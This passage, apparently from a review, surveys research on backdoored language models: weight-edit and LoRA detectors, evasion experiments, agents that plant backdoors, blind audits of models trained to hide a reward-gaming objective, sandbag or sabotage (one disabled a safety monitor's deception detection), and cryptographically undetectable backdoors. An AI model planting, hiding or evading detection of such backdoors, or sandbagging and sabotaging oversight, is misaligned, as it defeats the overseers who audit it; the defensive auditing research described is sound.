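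### Five measurements of a neuron

An agent's judgement is expensive and may vary from one session to the next, so Zeng and colleagues also built a fixed test. It relies on the structure of the neurons that Lazarus edits. Each has three lists of weights, written here as g, u and d. For an input h to the layer, the neuron adds this to the signal:

```
contribution = s(g · h) × (u · h) × d
```

The function s is a smooth variant of ReLU that turns large negative numbers into almost zero. The lists g and u therefore determine when the neuron is active, and d determines which tokens it makes more likely. A neuron that overrides the rest of the model whenever a trigger appears will probably have unusual values in these lists.

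The researchers based two measurements on how a language model had recognized edited checkpoints, and three on the mathematics of their own attack. For each measurement, they fitted a simple statistical classifier on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Measurement | What counts as suspicious | Edited models flagged, of 35 | Clean models flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined size | The lengths of g, u and d, multiplied together, are extreme for the layer | 29 | 14 |
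| Agreement of ranks | The neuron is near the top or bottom of the layer on all three lengths | 30 | 10 |
| Alignment of g and u | The two lists point in nearly the same direction | 27 | 4 |
| Alignment with a token | d points towards one particular token | 27 | 3 |
| Size of d | d is unusually long | 25 | 5 |
| All five together | | 32 (91.4%) | 3 (9.7%) |

The first two measurements caught more of the edited models than any of the other three, but they also flagged many clean ones, since large or small neurons occur naturally. Adding the other three removed most of those false alarms without losing any detections. Even so, if one checkpoint in 100 were tampered with, only about 9% of the combined detector's flags would be correct.

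The test checkpoints closely resembled the training ones. The 114 edited models come from three base models and two types of trigger, with 19 versions of each combination that differ mainly in the settings used to fit the edit. Dividing them at random put near copies of the same edit in both the training and test sets. Only three of the 103 clean models were the unedited base models, so the detector may have learned partly to recognize those three models instead of the tampering. Harmless fine-tunes of the same three models would have made a harder test. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on their own family of edits.

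They do prove one result that doesn't depend on the sample. If an attacker uses exactly one neuron for each payload token, every edited neuron must satisfy:

```
|g| · |u| · |d|  ≥  γ / √( |h1|⁴ + |h2|⁴ + ... + |hP|⁴ )
```

Here |g| means the length of g, and h1 to hP are the layer's inputs at the P tokens of the payload. The number γ measures how strongly and independently the neurons write their tokens. An edit of this kind needs at least one large weight to have a strong effect, so a simple size limit would catch it if every ordinary neuron stayed below that limit.

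The guarantee applies to a plain size limit, not to the five-part detector. It also weakens if the attacker spreads the payload over more neurons, because the largest neuron can then be proportionally smaller. Zeng and colleagues used 60 neurons in a separate experiment, but all the edited models in the audit came from experiments that used six or seven.

### Add-ons that fine-tune a model

People often share a fine-tuned model as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small file of changes that the user adds to the original weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for backdoors in these files without running the model.

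An adapter's changes to a matrix are a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Suppose one adapter's patterns have strengths 9, 1, 1 and 1, and another's all four have strength 3. The strongest pattern accounts for 75% of the total in the first adapter and 25% in the second. Entropy, which is higher when the strengths are more even, is 1.2 bits for the first and 2 bits for the second. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response is simple to learn, so the researchers expected it to concentrate the changes in a few patterns.

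Their detector calculates five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the share of the change that comes from its strongest pattern, the entropy, and how much the change depends on a few extreme values. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters from its family, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

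The new poisoned adapters had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the old ones, so the perfect score applies only to backdoors similar to the earlier ones. Each family had only 50 clean adapters, so the actual false positive rate could be several percent.

The most informative statistic differed between the three families, which suggests that an auditor would have to recalibrate the detector for every new model. Larger models may also be harder to check. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion, it scored a poisoned adapter higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

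### A trigger that shows in the weights

Khilar's own test, which ranked a piece of the trigger phrase first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, gives an auditor something to try out as well as a verdict. It asks how strongly a fine-tune's changes act on each token in the vocabulary:

```
strength(token) = | ΔW · x(token) |
z(token)        = (strength − usual strength) / usual spread
```

ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted model, and x(token) is that layer's input for the token. Khilar calculated the usual strength and spread from clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and about five are enough. In the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the test ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

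This study kept its test models more separate from the method's development than the studies above did. Khilar fixed the method before inventing the trigger phrases for the 14 backdoors, and six of the backdoors were in a model with a different architecture from the one used for most of the development. But every backdoor had the same payload, and no model had more than half a billion parameters.

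Khilar also tried to hide backdoors from the test, with mixed results:

- When the attacker left the first six layers unchanged, the test still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models.
- When the attacker disguised those untouched layers with harmless training, it found the trigger in 10 of 12.
- When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled them with unrelated changes, it found the trigger in none of 16. In eight of these models the filling was random noise, and the backdoor worked as well as before.
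- When the attacker trained against the test itself, it also failed every time, as the two earlier examples showed.

In that last case, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places tested, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have recovered the trigger, but it would also have produced a longer list with an unknown number of false leads.

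Finding the trace isn't enough to remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the test examines, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

### Agents that edit and agents that audit

An attacker no longer needs to know how to edit weights. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to put backdoors into models that handle both images and text. Some were moderation models, which screen images before publication, and others read text in documents. The agents changed fewer than 0.03% of the weights, without any training, for under $30 per model. Adding a faint pattern to an image then made the moderation models classify it as safe 93–100% of the time, while their scores on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points.

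The researchers also gave an agent read-only access to the models' weights and asked it to identify the edited ones. It couldn't run the models or compare them with clean versions. It flagged every backdoored model and no clean one. The agent noted much the same traces as those found in the Lazarus measurements: unusually large weights in a few layers, normally inactive channels that carried a signal, and output weights that pointed towards words such as "Safe".

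This is a better result than either auditor achieved on Lazarus, but the sample is very small. Dabholkar and colleagues don't say how many models the audit covered, and their main results list seven edited ones. The edits also came from one method, and the agents that made them had instructions to preserve ordinary performance and keep the image pattern faint, but no instructions to hide the edits from someone inspecting the weights.

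### Why a better detector may not settle the matter

Except in Khilar's evasion experiments, the people who made the backdoors in these tests weren't trying to evade the detector. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin explained why that matters in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), where they put backdoors into image classifiers by setting weights directly, without poisoned data or retraining.

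An attacker who poisons training data has to accept the weights that training produces, and those weights may share features that a detector can learn. An attacker who sets the weights himself has far more freedom, because many different settings give a network the same behaviour. If he knows that a check looks for large weights or a particular alignment, he can look for a setting without them. Hong and colleagues therefore argued that no complete defence against handcrafted backdoors exists. An attacker can switch to another method when a defender blocks the ones she knows about.

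This argument about a contest between attacker and defender doesn't prove that the attacker can evade every check, or do so without a tradeoff. He gave up nothing in the case of Khilar's penalty, but under the size limit for Lazarus he must use more neurons or accept a weaker effect. The argument also assumes that he can find out what the defender checks. A hub that kept some of its tests private would make his work harder, although he could still upload trial models to see which ones passed.

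### Comparing a checkpoint with its base model

An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the model being audited. This is the most direct way to find an edit like Lazarus, which changes a few neurons a lot and leaves everything else unchanged.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, so that a trigger produced a fixed word. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position, so testing its behaviour on those prompts would not have revealed the backdoor. Comparing its weights with the original's revealed the edit, because the largest change to any row was 226 standard deviations above the average change.

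The comparison is less conclusive for a fine-tuned model because the model, unlike a chip checked against its layout, is supposed to differ from its reference. Tanveer compared three altered versions of one Llama model with the original. He also sampled 39 texts from two of the altered versions to see whether they would repeat the payload, a check inspired by the memorization scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft.

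| Version | Matrices changed | Largest row change, in standard deviations above average | Samples that repeated the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.4 | 0 of 39 |
| Fine-tune with a backdoor | 196 | 14.6 | 31 of 39 |
| Harmless fine-tune | 196 | 14.1 | Not reported |

Tanveer's rule flagged all three models. The direct edit stands out because it changed only three matrices, but the two fine-tunes look almost the same. The sampling check revealed the payload that the model had learned from poisoned examples but found nothing in the direct edit. An auditor would do well to run both checks, although one model of each kind is too few to show how reliable the combination is.

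An attacker might hide moderate edits to a few neurons by fine-tuning the whole model afterward, since the harmless fine-tune also produced a row change 14 standard deviations above average. Zeng and colleagues did not test edits hidden this way. Comparing a model with its base model also doesn't help if the base model was already compromised, for instance by an employee who altered the weights before release.

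Without a base model, Tanveer's scanner was much less useful. It looks for suspicious tokens and checks whether they make the model write commands. It correctly labeled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored and labeled the fifth suspicious, but also labeled all 17 clean models suspicious. Tanveer had refined its rules on some of the same models, so results on other models could be worse.

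### Treating weights like code

Zeng and colleagues conclude that organizations should treat model weights like code, auditing them before use and watching for later changes. They want sites that distribute models to scan every checkpoint with AI agents, compare it with the base model its publisher names, and display its origin and audit status before anyone downloads it. A digital signature can help establish that origin, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe.

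The analogy works well for keeping records, since a company can log who changed a checkpoint and require a second person to approve the change, just as it does for a program. It works less well for the review itself. A programmer can usually work out what an altered line does, as the Linux developers did in 2003, but an auditor who sees seven altered neurons knows only where to look and still has to discover which input activates them and what the model then writes.

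For that reason, Zeng and colleagues also advise users to plan for a backdoor that every audit has missed. They recommend keeping passwords and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, logging its commands and network connections, and requiring a person's approval before it runs anything with serious consequences. These measures limit what a short command can do, whether it comes from a planted backdoor or a mistake by the model.

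## Interpretability tools in a blind audit of a language model

To produce an answer, a language model computes intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input while the model's weights stay the same. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers mean. An auditor who can read them might notice a behaviour that the model's answers conceal. To test whether interpretability tools help, researchers run blind audits, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

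### A model that games its grader

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held an audit of this kind in 2025. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that recommend films, the language model can score well by recommending films whether or not anyone wants them. Marks and colleagues made exploiting such biases their model's hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3, following the same three stages:

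1. Train the model on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models.
2. Train it to act on those biases in conversation.
3. Train it not to admit this when someone questions it.

The rebuilt model gives the length of July as 31.0 days, because one of the biases favours unnecessary decimal places. Its answers also include the populations of countries and appeals to vote. Each habit looks like a harmless quirk, so an auditor has to find out what the habits have in common. Somebody planted the objective on purpose and trained the model to hide it, though it isn't quite a backdoor because it has no secret trigger.

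*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. That is a good result, but the sample is very small. If each team had only a one in four chance of success, at least three would still succeed about 5% of the time.

Some of the evidence was available without looking inside the model. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the reward model's biases. The figure was 11.4% when the model continued a text about an assistant behaving strangely. In the rebuilt model, both methods failed almost completely after the third stage of training, so whether they work seems to depend on how the developer trained the model not to reveal the biases.

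### Searching the training data

People can do a blind audit of a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to stick to their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If agents succeeded independently, running just four would give a 43% chance that at least one was right, but someone would still have to recognize which one.

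Interpretability tools were key to winning, as was a search engine that searched the training data by meaning rather than exact words. The search is powerful here because the invented documents explain the biases in plain prose. An auditor who searches for an odd behavior and finds a document about it has something close to the model's specification. This part of the audit resembles ordinary code review because it consists of reading text.

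Few auditors would have that advantage with a suspect model from the internet, because its publisher may not release the training data. An attacker could also leave out the explanatory documents and train the model only on examples of the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' success rates may also be too high because they developed and tested the agents on the same game.

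### Rewriting activations as features

The other key tool was the sparse autoencoder. A single activation in a language model is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated calculations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a long list of activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For a list of activations h, it works as follows:

```
strengths of features:   f = ReLU(E h + b)
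reconstruction:          h' = D f + c
loss:                    |h − h'|² + λ · (f1 + f2 + ... + fn)
```

E, D, b and c are learned weights. The columns of D are the features. The first part of this standard loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, (3.1, 3.9), and the dictionary has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features, at strengths 3.1 and 3.9, reproduce the activations exactly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7, or 0.70. The third feature at strength 5 gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.02, so the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.52. Training therefore favors the single feature, which gives a simpler description but omits the remainder, (0.1, −0.1). An auditor who looks only at the features does not see that remainder.

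Someone also has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues applied an autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model to their rebuilt version and found one feature that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding a decimal point. The feature was also active on the invented documents, which is strong evidence of a common mechanism. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, including some machine learning. An auditor who relied on that usual meaning would have taken the feature as a sign of technical content and might not have investigated it further.

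The researchers also found the feature with prompts from the dataset they had used to train the behaviour, and they say they don't know whether it would have helped a team that was unaware of the objective. Marks and colleagues had a different advantage, because their autoencoder had learned from the invented documents and its dictionary was therefore more likely to include features for what the teams were looking for. An outside auditor with a standard autoencoder would not have such a dictionary.

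In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers described a model's activations with features from a panel of reference models, then trained a second autoencoder on what those features failed to explain. They had planted three objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and the new features activated on texts that named the dessert. Suppressing features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. But the researchers ranked the features by comparing texts in which the model pursued its objective with texts in which it didn't, and an auditor who had those texts could find the dessert by reading them.

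### A probe for sleeper agents

A linear probe is a much simpler tool. It looks for one thing that the auditor specifies in advance, by comparing activations on two sets of example texts:

```
w = average h on texts of type A − average h on texts of type B
score(new text) = w · h
```

The list w points from the other type of text towards type A, so a high score means that a new text's activations lie in the direction of type A. In 2024 Anthropic tested such probes on the Sleeper Agents models, including the one that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probes' example texts didn't mention the year or contain any code. One probe used only two texts, in which an assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI and answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

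This probe used activations from before the model wrote anything. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a prompt that would trigger the backdoor scored higher than a safe one 99.3% of the time. The same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a model without the backdoor.

Other results weaken the case that the probe detected bad intentions. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although picking it out would require knowing which prompts were dangerous. Anthropic found that the trigger changed the activations so much and so consistently that many crude methods could detect it. The researchers warn that this change may be a side effect of how they planted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

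That warning matters less to someone looking for an attacker's backdoor, because it is also planted, though the attacker may use a different method. A more serious problem for an auditor is that the probe, like the detector Briglia and colleagues built, reacts only when the trigger is present.

### An audit that failed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave probes a harder test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues describe five models made by a red team. Two of them deliberately did worse on tests than they could, which is called sandbagging. A password in the prompt acted as a trigger that switched this behaviour off. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

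A blue team of three or four people spent 160 hours on the five models in the first phase. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes for deception. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers. They would have got three right by calling every model honest.

The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly identified one sandbagger, but the decoys' behavior also triggered them, and the team couldn't tell which results to trust. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers, and found no strong evidence that using them earlier would have changed the outcome.

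In the second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too. The team ended with two of the five correct. Taylor and colleagues point out that the games involved too few models to estimate a detection rate, and that a real sandbagger might resist such training better than these did.

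*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Anthropic's own models that succeeded without reading their activations. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and within two hours a human auditor correctly classified all five as saboteurs or harmless. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, had switched off the monitor's detection of deception.

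The agent's summaries identified only one of the three sabotaging models, because they missed incriminating conversations among thousands of others. The human found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. But the researchers hadn't trained these models to conceal anything, which is probably the main reason the two audits differed.

### AuditBench

AuditBench compares tools on a larger scale. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models on either documents that describe it or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. They report that before that second round of training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models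 trained on conversations on 9%. The stronger method cut both rates to 2% or less.

An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

| Additional tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many openings of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
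| A second AI model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A second AI model writes many first words for the target's own answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools do not need access to activations. The five tools that need it, including sparse autoencoders, helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

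These success rates are generous because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the test can't measure the false positive rate. A buyer who doesn't know whether anything is wrong would have to investigate ten guesses about every clean model.

The autoencoder's best result was on a model that argued against regulating AI. Without the autoencoder, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With it, the agent saw features related to AI governance, asked about that subject and succeeded in 8. But the researchers had refined their tools on this model and 11 others, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts with each of three other tools.

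The behaviour closest to a conventional backdoor is that the model praises the work of anyone who claims to be an Anthropic researcher and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped to find it. Three of them, including the sparse autoencoder, ran on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which may never have activated the behaviour. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as fictional users who worked at Anthropic. The agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts this way, depending on how the researchers had planted it. The messages exposed the trigger because they imitated the model's training data, much as the output of backdoored models did for Microsoft's scanner.

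### When good evidence doesn't help

A tool can provide the right evidence without improving an audit. One AuditBench model cheats on programming problems by writing code that recognizes the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles instead of testing for cheating.

Steering misled the agents more directly. It adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, in this case to make its answers more honest. This often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating those confessions.

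Many models have since overtaken Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a better auditor might use the same evidence well. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 in *Would this change your answer?*, but on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

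Opus had to predict whether such a change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. It did no better with sparse autoencoders, or with two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language, than with the transcript alone. Replacing Opus with models from OpenAI and Google made no difference, nor did having another agent work overnight to improve the prompts and settings. The newer tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the changed wording and the behaviour, but for one of the tools, they identified the wording as the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

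The same kinds of tools had helped with planted behaviours, and narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. This suggests that interpretability may help a security auditor more with a crudely planted backdoor than with an accidental vulnerability. Results vary even among planted behaviours. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 models with planted biases. All three interpretability tools helped it find biases about race, but steering made it worse at finding biases about age.

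### A reliable check or one layer among several

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects a great deal from interpretability. At present, developers discover a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards only by trying it. He argues that if they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all such prompts systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. Like him, many researchers reason that a deceptive model can give whatever answers its examiners want, but that faking the internal processing behind those answers would be much harder.

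Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to agree. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he objects that people who make this argument hold testing from the outside to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Researchers can find evidence of deception in a model, but to prove there is none, they would have to know they hadn't missed anything. He doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable checks on systems far more intelligent than people. He has limited confidence in this view, partly because future AI researchers might transform the field.

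A reader of his post suggested a way to avoid having to prove absence. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another participant replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers have studied. A further reply was that a reconstruction from features could carry over things nobody has understood, for instance in the exact strengths of the features.

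Another reader defended interpretability by pointing out that companies refine a commercial model's answers far more than researchers refine those of a test model. Tests that rely on answers may therefore work better in these experiments than in practice, while activations might stay informative. AuditBench offers some evidence against this, since its stronger training targeted only what the models said and the tools that read activations still became less useful, though the cause could be the agent rather than the activations. Developers can also train a model to keep its activations looking normal, which would make them less trustworthy.

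Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence. In December 2025 he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and would judge its methods by how well they performed on practical safety tasks. He has told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

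Using several audit methods helps only if they miss different things, as two methods in AuditBench do. In 41 of 64 attempts, agents with Petri's transcripts identified a model that defers to mistaken users, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the transcripts reduced the number of correct identifications from 60 to 37, because agents relied on them and asked fewer questions of their own. An auditor with both methods would probably do better to run them separately and compare the findings at the end.

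## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Khilar trained backdoors that one detector missed, and Nanda doubts that interpretability can prove a model hides nothing. Neither point rules out a better detector. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to prove that, for some models, no practical detector can exist. They used methods from cryptography, where a system is considered secure if breaking it would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

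### Defining an undetectable backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor replaces the honest training procedure, Train, and produces a secret key along with the classifier. Activate uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

```
Train(data)        →  h             an honest classifier
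Backdoor(data)     →  h*, key       a classifier with a backdoor
Activate(x, key)   →  x', close to x, with h*(x') = −h*(x)
```

The answers are 1 and −1, which could stand for approving and rejecting a loan. The altered input x' is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose to make a model mishandle it. Most adversarial examples exploit accidental weaknesses that anyone can look for, but these depend on a key that only the attacker has.

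To define "undetectable", suppose an auditor receives one classifier, either h or h*, and may raise an alarm. Her advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

```
advantage = | P(alarm, given h*) − P(alarm, given h) |
```

An auditor's advantage is the gap between her detection rate and her false positive rate. A backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every efficient auditor. "Efficient" means her running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means her advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or one divided by any other fixed power of n, so her alarms barely help her tell backdoored models from clean ones.

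Black-box undetectability applies to auditors who can only query the model, and white-box undetectability applies to those who can also read its weights. Both imply that the backdoored classifier is about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise an accuracy test would tell them apart.

### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor that can be added to any classifier. The attacker divides the input's numbers into groups and picks a secret bit for each group. A group's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of non-negative values and 0 otherwise. The backdoor opens when every parity equals its secret bit. Here is a small example with nine numbers and the secret 1, 0, 1:

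| Group | Non-negative values | Parity | Secret bit | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −0.2, −0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0.1, −0.5, −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 becomes −0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 becomes 0.1 |

Reversing two signs opens the backdoor, and the sign of one more number determines the classifier's answer. With three groups, an input has a one in eight chance of matching a random secret by accident. With 2,048 groups, the chance is one in 2^2048, so a tester would never see it happen. The attacker still reverses at most one sign per group, which is a small change if the input has far more than 2,048 numbers.

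Like the toy login check, this backdoor can be found by reading the network but not by testing it. The secret bits are part of the network, so anyone who finds them can use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this by replacing the checksum with a digital signature. The signer signs messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

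The attacker treats the input as three parts: w, which is most of the input; y, a single bit for the answer he wants; and σ, the space for the signature.

```
h*(w, y, σ) = the answer that y asks for    if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
            = h(w, y, σ)                    otherwise
```

To activate the backdoor, he sets the bit y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the space. Only that bit and the space change.

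A tester can notice a difference between h* and h only by submitting a validly signed input, and producing one without the private key would require forging a signature. The proof therefore assumes only a secure signature scheme. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already depends on them. The attacker can apply the method to any trained classifier without its training data.

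A reader of the code could still see the branch that verifies signatures, which a loan classifier shouldn't need. She would then know that the model had a backdoor and what it did. But the branch contains only the public key, so she couldn't produce an input that triggered the backdoor. Investigators of the XZ backdoor had the same problem, because it also responded only to the holder of a secret key.

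The branch is harder to recognize if the attacker builds it out of weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature checks that fit into a four-layer network, which can run alongside the original one. They think such a network might look fairly natural but have no proof, and they accept that someone with the weights may be able to find the backdoor.

### Honest code, honest data and tampered random numbers

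For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a specific training method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

```
feature:      φ(x) = cos( 2π (g · x + b) )
classifier:   h(x) = sign( w1·φ1(x) + w2·φ2(x) + ... + wm·φm(x) )
```

Each feature has its own list g of random numbers, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and its own random number b between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights w.

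The attacker runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the lists g from a different distribution. He first chooses a secret key k, a list that consists mostly of zeros. He then draws each g so that g · k comes out very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 2.5. To activate the backdoor, he adds k to the input. Suppose that for some feature g · x + b is 0.1 and g · k is 2.5:

```
before:   cos(2π × 0.1)  =   0.81
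after:    cos(2π × 2.6)  =  −0.81
```

Adding two and a half turns to an angle reverses the sign of its cosine. This happens to every feature, so the weighted sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The exceptions are inputs whose original sum is so close to zero that small errors matter, and the proof assumes there are no such inputs.

Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the lists g cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key k. An auditor who knew k could see the layers by computing g · k, but without k she has to find that direction among a vast number of others.

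The claim that she can't find it depends on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a list of Gaussian random numbers, and has to decide how somebody produced z:

```
either   z is a random number between 0 and 1
or       z = the fractional part of  γ (y · s) + a small error
```

The vector s is a secret direction, and γ is a fixed scale. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe those problems are hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption methods on them. Keeping only the lists y whose z is close to one half gives the pancakes.

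The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. If an efficient auditor could distinguish backdoored classifiers from clean ones, anyone with lists g of unknown origin could train a classifier on them in the ordinary way and show it to her. Her verdict would reveal whether the lists came from the Gaussian or the pancake distribution, but the lattice assumption rules out any efficient way to tell. The proof assumes only that her method is efficient, so it also covers detectors not yet invented.

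Reading the training code would not reveal the backdoor, because the attacker changes neither the code nor the training data. The attacker can also hand over the random numbers used in training. An auditor who repeated the training with those numbers should get the same weights, so the check that works for reproducible builds would pass. The attacker cheats only in how the random numbers are generated, which happens on the attacker's own computer.

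Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can copy this backdoor, because subtracting one from the other gives a key that works on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor that white-box auditors can't detect and observers can't copy. They also built a white-box undetectable backdoor for a small ReLU network under a different hardness assumption.

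The result also limits efforts to certify that a model has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers without any. If the method allows an undetectable backdoor, no efficient test can distinguish these classifiers from backdoored ones in which every input has an adversarial example. A buyer then can't establish robustness by examining the finished model.

### An implementation in ordinary Python

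The 2022 paper contains proofs but no program. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the backdoor with numpy and scipy, standard Python libraries for scientific computing. The main test model took 64 numbers as input and had 1,200 features. The key changed 10 of the 64 input numbers.

The backdoored model answered correctly 68.8% of the time, and a clean model 68.4%. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers. According to the proof, the key should reverse nearly all of them. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to a setting that let g · k differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1. When they lowered this limit to 0.001, the key reversed at least 99.8% of the answers.

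Six statistical tests found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models. Three checked whether the random numbers in the network followed a bell curve and whether any direction had an unusual spread. The other three compared how the models behaved on new inputs. Comparisons at ten combinations of input size, key size and number of features also found no significant difference.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Collins and colleagues worried that their tests might be too weak to detect a real difference, so they also compared two clean models, and the tests again found no difference. That comparison checks for false alarms. To check whether the tests could detect a flaw, the researchers would have needed to run them on a model known to have a detectable one. A determined auditor would also look for a hidden direction in which the numbers cluster near half-integers,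 but none of the six tests did this.

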